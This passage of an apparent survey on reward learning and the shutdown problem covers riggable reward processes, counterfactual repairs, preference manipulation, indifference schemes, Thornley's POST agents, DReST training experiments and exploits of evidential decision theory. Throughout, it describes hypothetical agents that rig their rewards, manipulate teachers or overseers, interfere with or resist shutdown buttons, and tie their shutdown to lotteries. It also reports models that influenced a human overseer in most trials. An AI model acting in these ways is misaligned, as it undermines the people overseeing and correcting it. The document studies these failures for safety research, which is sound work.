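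They then trained agents on a small grid with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The father stands one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Money to the north is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope to the south is worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gives each career a weight of one half. For comparison, a second agent pursues the career the mother *would* name, whether or not it asks her.

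| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | The comparison agent's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
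| A coin toss, but the parents agree | Asks the father, obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The first two cases are riggable. When the mother is sure to say "banker", the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear her say it, because knowing what she would say doesn't count as hearing it. When both parents are sure to say "doctor", the agent avoids them so that the banker reward keeps half its weight.

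With separate coin tosses, the agent asks the father because he is closer, not to get an easier career. This saves it 0.2, but it loses more than half its score when judged by the mother's answer, since the parents disagree half the time. That loss depends on the experimenters' decision to treat the mother as correct. The experiment therefore shows that an unriggable process can teach an agent the wrong thing. The chess example is better evidence that an agent can make an unriggable process select whichever reward is easier.

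*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes impatience as a further motive. An agent can wait for a human to choose between two rewards, or toss a coin and adopt the result. If the human is equally likely to choose either, the coin doesn't change the odds. An agent that would benefit from knowing its reward early therefore has a reason to toss the coin and ignore the human.

### Why the two properties are almost equivalent

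Armstrong and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to show unriggability is sufficient. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same probabilities to everything the agent might observe and leads to the same best policy, though constructing it may require a larger set of possible environments.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* illustrates the theorem with a ghost. The ghost has already chosen the child's career, and it possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child hears "banker" half the time from either parent, just as it would if each answer were a separate coin toss. But the answers reveal a fact settled in advance, so the process is uninfluenceable.

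The same construction works for the coin that triggers X, and it shows why the theorem doesn't remove the exploit. Suppose a ghost decides in advance whether X will happen, then makes the coin land on the face that produces that result. The agent cannot influence X, but its choice of trigger influences the coin instead. If the ghost has decided on X and the agent has picked heads as the trigger, the coin lands heads and R_1 is easy. If the agent has picked tails, the coin lands tails and R_1 is hard. Heads and tails remain equally likely under either choice, so the agent cannot distinguish this world from the ordinary one by anything it observes, and it earns 10 in both. To rule out the exploit, designers need to know that X is independent of the coin in the actual world.

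A process that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable can also become riggable when the agent learns more. If the child finds its mother's diary and learns that she will probably say "banker", the parents' answers no longer have equal odds, and the process becomes riggable. Similarly, an agent that learns the coin lands heads 60% of the time can give X a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 by choosing which side triggers it. With a ghost, or with parents who have agreed beforehand, a diary changes the expected answer by the same amount whomever the child asks.

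Designers can make a riggable process unriggable by adding a correction to the reward after each action. Suppose one action sets the reward to R, while another sets it to R or R′ by a coin flip. If the first action is the default, Armstrong and colleagues' correction replaces the coin's two options with 1.5R − 0.5R′ and 0.5R + 0.5R′, which average to R, so the expected reward function no longer depends on the action. But if the flip results in 1.5R − 0.5R′, the agent has a reason to lower R′, which neither original reward gave it.

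### The policy counterfactual

A better repair is to replace X with an event that the agent's actual behavior can't affect. Armstrong and O'Rourke choose a default policy and define Y as the event that X *would* have happened if the agent had followed it. They call this the policy counterfactual. The agent estimates Y from what it has learned about the initial state s of the world:

P(Y | history) = Σ P(s | history) × P(X | s, default policy), over every s

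The agent's actions can give it better evidence about s, but they can't change s or the default policy.

For the concert robot, the default policy is to ask every visitor for identification. A visitor would then get a wristband exactly when he or she is an adult, so Y is the event that the visitor is an adult. Following this policy would be a poor choice because asking costs the robot 1 each time, but the robot only has to imagine following it. With Y in place of X, the robot earns 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving anyone younger. A visitor who looks too young is an adult one time in three, so serving one has an expected reward of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, with or without a wristband. Handing out extra wristbands now brings only extra fines. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to visitors it believes are adults.

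The repair works in the coin example too. If the default is to leave X to the unrelated coin, each reward keeps a weight of one half on both heads and tails, and the agent scores 5 whichever trigger it picks. (If the default makes heads the trigger, the agent scores 10 whatever it does, so it again has no reason to interfere.)

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable process. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward. If the instruction refers to the reward that people would have written had they never turned the agent on, the agent can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about that reward by doing so.

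The drawback is that people can no longer use X to control the agent. If a guard takes away an adult's wristband because the adult is drunk, the robot has no reason to stop serving them, because they would still have received a wristband under the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that the policy counterfactual is unsuitable when people want X to direct the agent in the actual world. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process must settle a great deal in advance.

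An agent that learns from data may also get the counterfactual wrong. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Gorman and Armstrong imagine an AI that chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game. It pits a newcomer against a stronger player with an expensive mace, and the newcomer loses, overrates the mace and buys one. To discourage this, the designers score the AI on what the newcomer would have bought if their opinion of the weapons had not changed. But the newcomer has also learned from the match how to fight with a mace. The AI never sees the new skill without the new opinion, so it can't tell from its data which one leads to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the skill, it predicts a sale even with the old opinion, and the correction has no effect. Gorman and Armstrong doubt that even a counterfactual about the agent's whole policy is independent of everything else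 the agent considers. They regard a random future event as safer, because it carries no information about the present.

### Auxiliary events that are independent of the reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other repair, the causal counterfactual, uses a random event of this kind and lets people keep X as a control. It adds two auxiliary events. Y_1 can happen only if X does, and Y_2 only if X does not. The agent receives

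1_Y1 × R_1 + 1_Y2 × R_2

and therefore nothing when neither event happens. Both events must be unriggable, and the agent must never be able to rule out both. Y_1 must also be independent of R_1, and Y_2 of R_2. This last condition is the one that the coin-matching agent violates.

Once X has definitely happened, Y_2 is impossible and only R_1 can still affect the agent's reward, so the agent maximises R_1. Once X has definitely failed to happen, the agent maximises R_2 for the same reason. While X is still uncertain, independence means that the expected value of 1_Y1 × R_1 is P(Y_1) × E[R_1]. No policy can change P(Y_1), so the agent gains nothing by changing X or making it match a coin flip.

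In the coin example, no such events exist if the coin alone decides X. When heads triggers X, Y_1 can happen only on heads, so it can't be independent of a reward given only on heads. The designers have to add their own randomness. Suppose that one time in a hundred, an unrelated coin secretly overrides the trigger. Let Y_1 be an override that makes X happen and Y_2 an override that prevents it, each with probability 1/200. The agent's expected reward is 5/200 + 5/200 = 0.05 whichever face it has chosen, so it no longer gains by matching.

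For the concert robot, the human's spot checks provide the randomness. In one auxiliary event, the human checks an adult, who will then certainly have a wristband. In the other, the human checks somebody under 18, who will then certainly not have one. A drink adds 1 to the reward in the first event and subtracts 1 in the second, and drinks for unchecked visitors don't count.

The robot therefore plans its sales as if the human will check everyone, and it stops handing out extra wristbands. This is effective disbelief again. At the bar, the robot still serves visitors who have wristbands. If it gave a wristband to an adult-looking visitor and received no fine, there is a 2/299 chance that the human checked the visitor, and in that case the visitor must be an adult. Serving that visitor therefore has a small positive value, while serving somebody without a wristband has a negative one.

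Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof treats serving a drink as independent of the spot checks. This isn't strictly true, because a robot that serves only visitors with wristbands will serve every adult the human has checked. Their conclusion still holds because the human corrects the wristbands of all checked visitors, so the robot's decision at the door can't change how many checked adults it later serves.

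Like the 2010 shutdown scheme, the repair requires a source of randomness that the agent can neither predict nor reach.

### What an uninfluenceable reward leaves open

An agent that can't influence which reward counts may still have a bad reward. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* considers a process that always rewards the agent according to how much its human teacher smiles. The process is uninfluenceable because no action can change which reward it selects, but the agent has a strong incentive to drug the teacher.

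The post gives an example in which the more careful process is the riggable one. An AI is trying to find out whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one truthful and one a liar. If it asks one at random and accepts the answer, it may learn the wrong preference, but it cannot rig the process. Suppose instead that it must work out which guard is truthful and accept only that guard's answer. If death is easier to provide, the AI can avoid becoming certain which guard is truthful, or it can take control of that guard and force the answer "death".

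People's preferences also change over time, partly because of the AI systems they use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI as influencing a person's preferences if it changes the probabilities of the ways those preferences might develop, compared with doing nothing. This definition compares only probabilities, so an AI can use coupling to change preferences without meeting it. Suppose someone wants to hike on half of all weekends and watch films on the other half, regardless of the weather, and half of all weekends are sunny. An AI that makes this person want to hike exactly when it is sunny leaves the pattern of preferences as random as before. It changes what the person wants on half of all weekends, but the definition does not count this as influence.

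One objective that Carroll and colleagues study forbids influence in this sense and otherwise maximizes people's satisfaction at each moment. It would allow the AI to match hiking to sunshine, and would favor doing so. The person might be grateful for this, but the objective would also favor matching people's wishes to whatever the AI finds easy to supply.

Another of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare closely resembles the policy counterfactual. It judges outcomes by the preferences a person would have had if the AI had done nothing. They illustrate its weakness with Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. If the AI does nothing, Derek never tries poetry and still wants to be a poet. An AI that serves this preference will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he is now miserable. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each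 of the eight objectives either encourages unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows coupling in the training of a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then favors answers that the second model scores highly. Hahm and colleagues first taught a model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with a roughly even mixture of good answers that mentioned "AI" and worse answers that did not. GPT-4.1, another language model, then compared the answers in place of people. It chose the better answers, which usually mentioned "AI", even though it preferred the answer without the word 79% of the time when two answers were otherwise similar. Training then raised the share of answers that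 mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%.

The judges' comparisons recorded which answer was better but not why, so the second model learned to reward the word along with the quality. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer about equally good, the bias did not grow. The experiment shows that a model's own outputs can change what its training rewards, even when the judges have no preference for the feature that spreads. Hahm and colleagues built the link between word and quality into the model deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that models create such links on their own.

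## Whether an indifferent agent can bet sensibly

Several schemes for making an agent indifferent to its button also make it bet badly. Under the 2010 scheme, it will bet everything it owns that a wire is faulty, and Wentworth and Lorell's two sub-agents lose money to anyone who knows the real chance of a press. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, a post on an online forum, proves that any agent that will never pay to change the chance of some event must, in some situation, either bet badly on that event or have circular preferences.

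### Two conditions that conflict

Let C be the event, u a utility function, and A and B any two acts. The proof concerns two conditions:

- Sane pure bets: if P(C | A) = P(C | B) and E[u | A] > E[u | B], the agent prefers A to B.
- Weak indifference: if E[u | A, C] > E[u | B, C] and E[u | A, not C] > E[u | B, not C], the agent prefers A to B.

Sane pure bets requires the agent to maximise expected utility in the ordinary way when its choice doesn't change the chance of C, as when it decides which side of a bet to take. Weak indifference also applies when the agent's acts change that chance. If act A gives more than act B both when C happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer A, even if B makes the better of those two cases more likely.

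In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war and exactly one will win. The agent can send a courier to either country to place a bet on either one. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits. He also tries to persuade the king there to surrender, which lowers that country's chance of winning to 10%. In the table, the first letter of each act is the courier's destination and the second is the country the agent bets on.

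| Act | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | True average | Average with equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NN | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| NS | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| SS | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| SN | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The proof has four steps:

1. NN and NS give Northland the same chance of winning, and NS has the higher average. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers NS to NN.
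2. SS pays 0.1 more than NS whoever wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers SS to NS.
3. SS and SN give Northland the same chance, and SN has the higher average. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers SN to SS.
4. NN pays 0.1 more than SN whoever wins. By weak indifference, the agent prefers NN to SN.

The agent therefore prefers NS to NN, SS to NS, SN to SS and NN to SN, so whichever act it picks, it would rather have picked another. According to the post, one can build a similar case for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

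A commenter translates the story into one about shutdown. A win for Northland stands for the agent continuing to run. Sending the courier north stands for behavior that alarms the evaluators, and betting on Northland stands for starting long projects, such as factories, that pay off only if nobody interrupts them. Another commenter suggests tossing a coin to choose between NS and SN, which averages 0.8 and gives each country an even chance. This is a good choice here, but it doesn't remove the circle among the original four acts.

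The post argues that anyone who accepts sane pure bets and a more natural definition of indifference must also accept weak indifference. Under that definition, the agent doesn't care which of two acts it performs if they have the same expected utility given C and the same expected utility given not-C. Suppose A has higher expected utility than B both given C and given not-C, and imagine an act D with A's expected utility in each case but B's chance of C. D has higher overall expected utility than B and the same chance of C, so the agent prefers D to B. D and A differ only in the chance of C, so the agent is indifferent between them and therefore prefers A to B. A commenter asks how one would construct D. The post gives no general method, so the argument assumes that the agent has preferences about hypothetical acts as well as available ones.

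### Which condition each scheme gives up

An agent that maximises E[u | C] satisfies weak indifference and has no circular preferences, so it must violate sane pure bets. If it counts only the cases in which Northland wins, it ranks NN first with a score of 1.0, although NN's average across all cases is 0.1.

The post applies this to the formula of Soares and colleagues. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist a year from now. It can place a bet in a sealed container that nobody will open for 364 days, so the bet has no effect on whether anyone presses its button. If nobody presses the button, the agent gains one paperclip, and if somebody does, it loses a million. If the chance of a press is 99%, the bet loses about 990,000 paperclips on average. The agent counts only the case where nobody presses the button, so it values the bet at one paperclip and accepts.

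A commenter proposed accepting this asymmetry and building an AI that cares only about what happens while its switch is on. The post's author replied that such an AI would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody will press its button. But the commenter had a point in not wanting an AI to make contingency plans for doing well after a shutdown.

Fixed weights have the same problem. With a weight of one half on each country's victory, NN and SS score 0.5 and the much better acts NS and SN score 0.4. Intervening on the event doesn't help here, because the winner determines the payoff whatever caused the win. Another commenter proposes "causal utility mixing", which maximises

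λ_N × E[U_N | do(a), do(not pressed)] + λ_S × E[U_S | do(a), do(pressed)]

with the two weights fixed in advance. The interventions prevent coupling, but the agent still bets on the button at the odds its designers chose. The commenter accepts that such an agent "must be irrational in some way".

Karl's compensation rule gives up weak indifference instead. It uses the true chance of a press, so the agent bets on its button at the right odds, but the agent then has an incentive to make its bets win. Suppose it holds a bet that yields 10 units of normal utility after a press, which has a 10% chance, and it can raise that chance to 90% by giving up 1 unit. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and interfering has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the agent interferes.

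Both conditions are also open to doubt. The commenter who proposed causal utility mixing describes an AI that could boost human intelligence through careful studies, or do it faster with a virus that also makes people love the AI. Neither plan carries a real risk of a press, so under sane pure bets the agent prefers the virus. An agent may influence people's decisions even when the chances of a press are equal, just as an unriggable event may still be influenceable.

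Another comment objects to the indifference conditions because a shutdown can be evidence of low utility. Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be worth 0, 4 or 10, and somebody presses the shutdown button only when it is 0. The average is 0 when the button is pressed and 7 when it isn't. If the agent gives up 1 unit of utility to have somebody press the button after a 4 as well, these averages rise to 1 and 9. Weak indifference therefore requires the agent to do so, although the overall average falls from about 4.7 to 3.7 and the chance of a press doubles. The condition was supposed to stop an agent from giving up utility to change that chance, but it does so only if the agent can't choose which outcomes lead to a press.

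The post concludes that a good design should violate one or both conditions in limited, predictable ways. A designer can also define success without either condition. In *Human Control* (2023), an agent solves a shutdown problem if the expected utility for humans is not negative. Under that definition, bad bets matter only through their effect on humans' expected utility.

### Premises a designer could drop

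Thornley's theorems on the shutdown problem concern preferences in general, and bets are a special case. Thornley proves that an agent with a preference about its button will interfere with it. He also proves that such preferences are hard to avoid if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. If it regards X and Y as equal, it prefers every improvement on X to Y. Suppose such an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts in runs of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most 6.

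This makes a bet on the agent's own lifespan dangerous. If the agent was exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, a bet that rewards it only if the run is long gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. A third theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more to avoid shutdown. In Thornley's example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up 50 facts today to avoid a shutdown tomorrow.

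A designer who wants to escape these theorems has to drop a premise. Thornley considers several:

- The agent looks at least one step ahead, and prefers a higher chance of something better. Without these premises, it is unlikely to be useful.
- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. Armstrong's compensation term violates this premise, but leaves the failures that Soares and colleagues found.
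- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. Designers could train it to dislike tampering, but they couldn't be sure that the dislike would extend to decoy buttons, misleading arguments and methods nobody had thought of, or that it would outweigh a large enough prize.
- It is patient. An impatient agent has less reason to tamper, but is also less useful.
- Its preferences are complete.

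Thorstad thinks a dislike of tampering is less far-fetched than this suggests. A dog that would like to eat something foul may still prefer to drop it once its owner asks. A shutdown request also gives an agent evidence that continuing would be dangerous.

Thornley chooses to drop completeness. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences and models shutdown as a game in which a robot can defer to a person's decision, block its own shutdown or cause it.

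### Comparing only runs of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is a complete run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent prefers some runs to others of the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. "Preference" here describes behavior, so the agent prefers X if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Unlike a tie between equal options, this lack of preference remains however much either run is improved.

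Thornley responds to the concern that such an agent would resist shutdown at random by arguing that, outside simple training environments, an agent never chooses between one definite run length and another. Resisting might give a 99% chance of a long run and allowing shutdown a 1% chance, but short and long runs are possible with either choice. A competent agent won't give any length a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could then raise it.

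To settle such choices, Thornley adds the premise that an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one more likely, just as someone with no preference between the ice-cream flavors on a wheel won't bribe the server to bias the spin. Under the resulting condition, called Neutrality, the agent chooses X over Y if X is at least as good given every possible length and better given at least one. This is close to weak indifference, with lengths in place of C and not-C.

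Suppose an agent that allows shutdown makes one paperclip in a short run and three in a long one. If it resists, it makes one fewer in each case, but its chance of a long run rises from 10% to 90%. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average, compared with 1.2 for allowing shutdown. A neutral agent still allows shutdown, because it makes more paperclips that way whether the run is short or long.

Neutrality gives no answer when X is better at one length and Y at another, as with an investment that pays off only in a long run. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses whichever option has the highest value of

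Σ u_l(X_l), over every possible length l

X_l is the prospect X conditional on a run of length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for runs of that length. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of l, but this sum leaves those probabilities out. If an investment costs $1 in the first step and returns $3 in the second, investing scores 0 + 3 and taking the dollar now scores 1 + 1, so the agent invests.

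The derivation depends on a common scale for utilities at different lengths. Designers set this scale by training the agent to treat certain even gambles as equal, so that a gain at one length balances a loss at another. Suppose X has a higher sum than Y but is worse at some length. Thornley starts with a prospect slightly worse than X and shifts utility between lengths, in balanced steps that the agent doesn't mind, until the prospect is better than Y at some length and no worse at any. By Neutrality, the agent prefers this final prospect to Y. It also prefers X to the starting prospect, so it prefers X to Y.

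The scale also lets designers decide how much weight to give each length. The agent then acts as if the lengths had fixed probabilities, though it can have accurate beliefs about the real probabilities. Thornley regards this as an improvement on Armstrong's scheme, in which the agent plans as if it will never shut down and may make long-term investments that it will almost certainly have to abandon.

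A neutral agent can't bet sensibly on how long it will run. Suppose it has a 1% chance of a long run, weights long and short runs equally, and can take a bet that wins 2 in a long run and loses 1 in a short one. It values the bet at 0.5, but the bet loses 0.97 on average.

An indifferent agent can also be reckless. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if people let it continue. The chance that they do is 99% if it earns the money legally and 1% if it steals. Earning legally therefore brings in about $100 on average, and stealing about $3. The agent steals anyway, because stealing gets it $2 rather than $1 if people stop it and $102 rather than $101 if they let it continue. Thornley replies that the agent won't resist shutdown afterwards, so people can retrain it to care about the law.

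Thorstad compares this reasoning to a tax dodger's argument that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he doesn't pay. The argument ignores how paying affects his chance of going to jail. Thorstad adds that an agent can lose an unlimited amount by ignoring its influence over how long it runs, since a longer run could be worth any amount more. Thornley answers a similar objection by saying that the tax dodger prefers freedom to jail, whereas the agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. This defends the agent's consistency, but the people who wanted the extra output still lose it.

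### Tying the length of a run to a prize

These bad bets concern only the agent's lifespan. With coupling, the agent would also make bad bets on any lottery whose result it could connect to its shutdown. The next example follows from the formula for Neutrality+ but is not Thornley's.

Suppose the agent has a 1/10 chance of winning a prize that is worth 10 whether the run is long or short. The two lengths have equal weight. Before the draw, the agent can set up a device that makes the run long if it wins and short if it loses.

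| | Average prize in a long run | Average prize in a short run | Score with equal weights | True average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length unrelated to the prize | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long run only after a win | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The agent sets up the device even though the device doesn't improve the chance of winning. Even if that chance were one in a million, the score with a perfect device would still be 5. This is the infinite improbability drive again, except that the weight on the long run limits it.

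The derivation assumes that X_l is an ordinary conditional prospect, as in Thornley's calculations, and that the agent can commit itself before the draw. It doesn't require equal weights. If designers give the long run a weight of only 0.05, arranging a long run only after a win scores 0.5, which isn't worthwhile. But the agent can instead arrange a short run only after a win and score 9.5. More lengths make the problem worse. With ten equally weighted lengths, the agent can assign one to losses and spread its wins over the other nine, for a score of 9.

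Intervening on the length instead of conditioning on it would block the exploit, as it does for the button, but the agent would still bet on its lifespan at the wrong odds.

Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents can gain by managing the news, and gives an example. A coin decides whether an agent's third step earns nothing or $3, and people will probably shut the agent down before that step if the coin is favorable. The agent can build a robot beforehand that resists shutdown after a favorable toss. Its average in a short run stays at $2 and its average in a long run rises from $2.50 to about $3.33, so it builds the robot. (Since the robot also raises true average earnings, from $2.30 to $3.20, the prize example isolates the exploit better.)

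Thornley nevertheless expects little trouble in practice, for several reasons. The agent has to commit in advance, as under the 2015 formula, because a prize it has already won is worth the same at either length. Wanting the device before the draw but not after violates the axiom of independence, under which mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third should not change the preference between them. Thornley notes that violating independence can expose an agent to a series of trades that leaves it worse off, so the agent might want to rewrite its own preferences.

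Commitments also have costs, which can deter the agent from making them. If the robot costs $1, the agent doesn't build it, because with equal weights the robot adds only about $0.42 to the score. But how well a cost deters the agent depends on the stakes. In the prize example, the device adds 4 to the score, so the agent would pay almost 4 for it, although the lottery is worth only 1.

Thornley next replies that a neutral agent makes no effort to hide. Suppose it can build the robot secretly for $1, or openly for $0.50 with a 99% chance that people will shut it down at once. It chooses the open method because that saves money at every length. This helps if secrecy costs more and people notice before the robot can act.

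Thornley expects that in most cases the agent would make a fairly benign commitment to shut itself down immediately after any news except the very best. It would resist shutdown at most as often as the very best news arrives. Such an agent is much safer than one that always resists, but in the prize example it would shut itself down early nine times in ten.

Conditioning on length can also mislead an agent that has built nothing. In another of Thornley's cases, an agent that resists shutdown and survives takes that success as evidence of its own power, so it expects to make 10 paperclips in a long run. If it resists, it expects none in a short run. If it allows shutdown, it expects 3 in a long run and 1 in a short one. Resisting scores 10 + 0 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 3 + 1 = 4, so Neutrality+ favors resisting, even if the agent reasons causally about its acts.

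Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put almost no effort into resisting, which in the example raises its chance of a long run only from 10% to 10.01%. Surviving after cooperating is also good news, because it suggests that people will let the agent pursue its goals.

### Experiments with agents trained this way

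In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose at random between run lengths and to do well at whichever length they chose. The agents move around small grids and collect coins of different values before shutdown. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time, or a coin worth 4 if it presses the button. The ideal agent presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin it can reach. It collects 3 on average, whereas an ordinary maximiser collects 4.

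The training method, called DReST, has the agent play the same grid many times without remembering its earlier runs. The reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c / m

Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, n is the number of earlier runs of the same length, and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first run's length in the second multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't remember which length it chose last time, so its best option is to choose at random.

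Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and A2C, on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent chose between lengths, where an even split between two lengths scored 1. They measured usefulness by the share of coin value the agent collected out of the total available for the length it chose.

| | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, DReST |
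| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The ordinary agents did better than the DReST agents on the training grids and worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids. The third agent in the table is a small language model, which answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids. On 1,000 test questions, the ordinary version always delayed shutdown and took the larger coin. The DReST version did so 436 times, and took the smaller coin without delaying shutdown the other 564 times.

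The language models also faced 100 scenarios in which they could influence a human overseer. Doing so raised the expected reward but reduced oversight, while leaving the overseer alone gave a higher reward at each given length. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. This is a large improvement, but Neutrality would require 0%. A rate near 50% would be expected from a model that had learned to choose at random between lengths, but had not learned to avoid giving up reward at each length to change how likely each length is.

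Cullen and colleagues build on an earlier experiment by Thornley and others, which used simpler agents that each learned a single grid. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests agents in more realistic settings by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work. The agent can check that a request is genuine before deciding whether to stop.

Cullen and colleagues leave tests of Neutrality+ in environments with chance events to future work, so their results don't show whether a trained agent would tie its shutdown to a lottery. The reward formula gives some reason for concern. Suppose each of 32 runs has a 1/10 chance of containing a coin, the agent sees whether it does before choosing a length, and it can collect the coin at either length. With λ = 0.9, an agent that chooses evenly at random expects a total reward of about 3.3. An agent that makes the run long when there is a coin and short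 when there isn't expects about 6.7, because long runs are rare and the formula gives larger rewards for rare lengths. It collects no more coins than the random agent, and it doesn't need a way to commit in advance, since training rewards the whole pattern of choices.

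## Evidential decision theory and evidence from one's own acts

The agents described so far condition on events that happen to them, such as a button press or a long run. An agent that follows evidential decision theory conditions on its own act, so it may choose an act that is a sign of good outcomes but does not cause them.

### Managing the news

Lewis charged in 1981 that this was "an irrational policy of managing the news". The standard example, the smoking lesion, has the same structure as Cheryl's bananas and migraines. Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it doesn't cause cancer. A lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer, but smokers with the lesion get cancer no more often than nonsmokers with it, and the same is true among people without it. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) reports knowing of nobody who denies that Susan should smoke.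 But smoking is evidence of the lesion, so an evidential agent that takes the correlation at face value doesn't smoke.

Since smoking really does cause cancer, Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, prefers an example about chewing gum. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them like gum, which protects against abscesses. The death rates are:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
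| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows. But suppose that 95% of chewers have the gene and only 5% of other people do. Then about 85% of chewers die of abscesses, compared with about 15% of other people. An evidential agent that knows only these two death rates chooses not to chew, even though chewing would lower its risk.

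Evidential reasoning looks better in Newcomb's problem. A predictor examines you and then fills two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expects you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expects you to take both. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 given that you take only the opaque box and $101,000 given that you take both. Neal calculates that evidential decision theory favors taking only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Causal decision theory favors taking both at any accuracy, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

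Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for Lewis's charge because people still disagree about the problem. Some theories that give no weight to good news for its own sake also recommend taking one box.

### Why the coin and the arm don't tempt an evidential agent

An evidential agent with an ordinary utility function gains nothing from the arm that presses a shutdown button on tails. The coin is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and building the arm is no evidence about how it will land, so

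E[u | build the arm] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Watching the coin also scores 5. The shutdown agent scored 10 because its objective left out the tails cases. The evidential agent leaves out only the cases in which it doesn't build the arm, and half of those are heads and half are tails.

An evidential agent can go wrong only if its act is already correlated with something it can't affect. The correlation can come from a gene, a lesion or another person.

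### An e-mail sent only in selected cases

Benya_Fallenstein (2014), in *Exploiting EDT*, describes how to make an evidential agent pay for good news. (The username belongs to Benja Fallenstein, who also devised the lottery version of the shutdown exploit.) The agent invests in the stock market. It gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would force a company's chief executive to resign and cost the agent $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the agent's source code, is extremely good at predicting AI systems, and can find out whether there is a scandal. The researcher takes three steps:

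1. Find out whether there is a scandal.
2. Predict whether the agent would pay $100 million if an e-mail asked it to.
3. Send the e-mail if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would not pay. Otherwise send nothing.

The e-mail contains an explanation of the whole procedure and a request for the money. The evidential agent pays because, given the e-mail, paying implies that there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing implies that there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million.

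Its payment has no effect on the scandal. Comparing an agent that would pay with one that would refuse makes this clear:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
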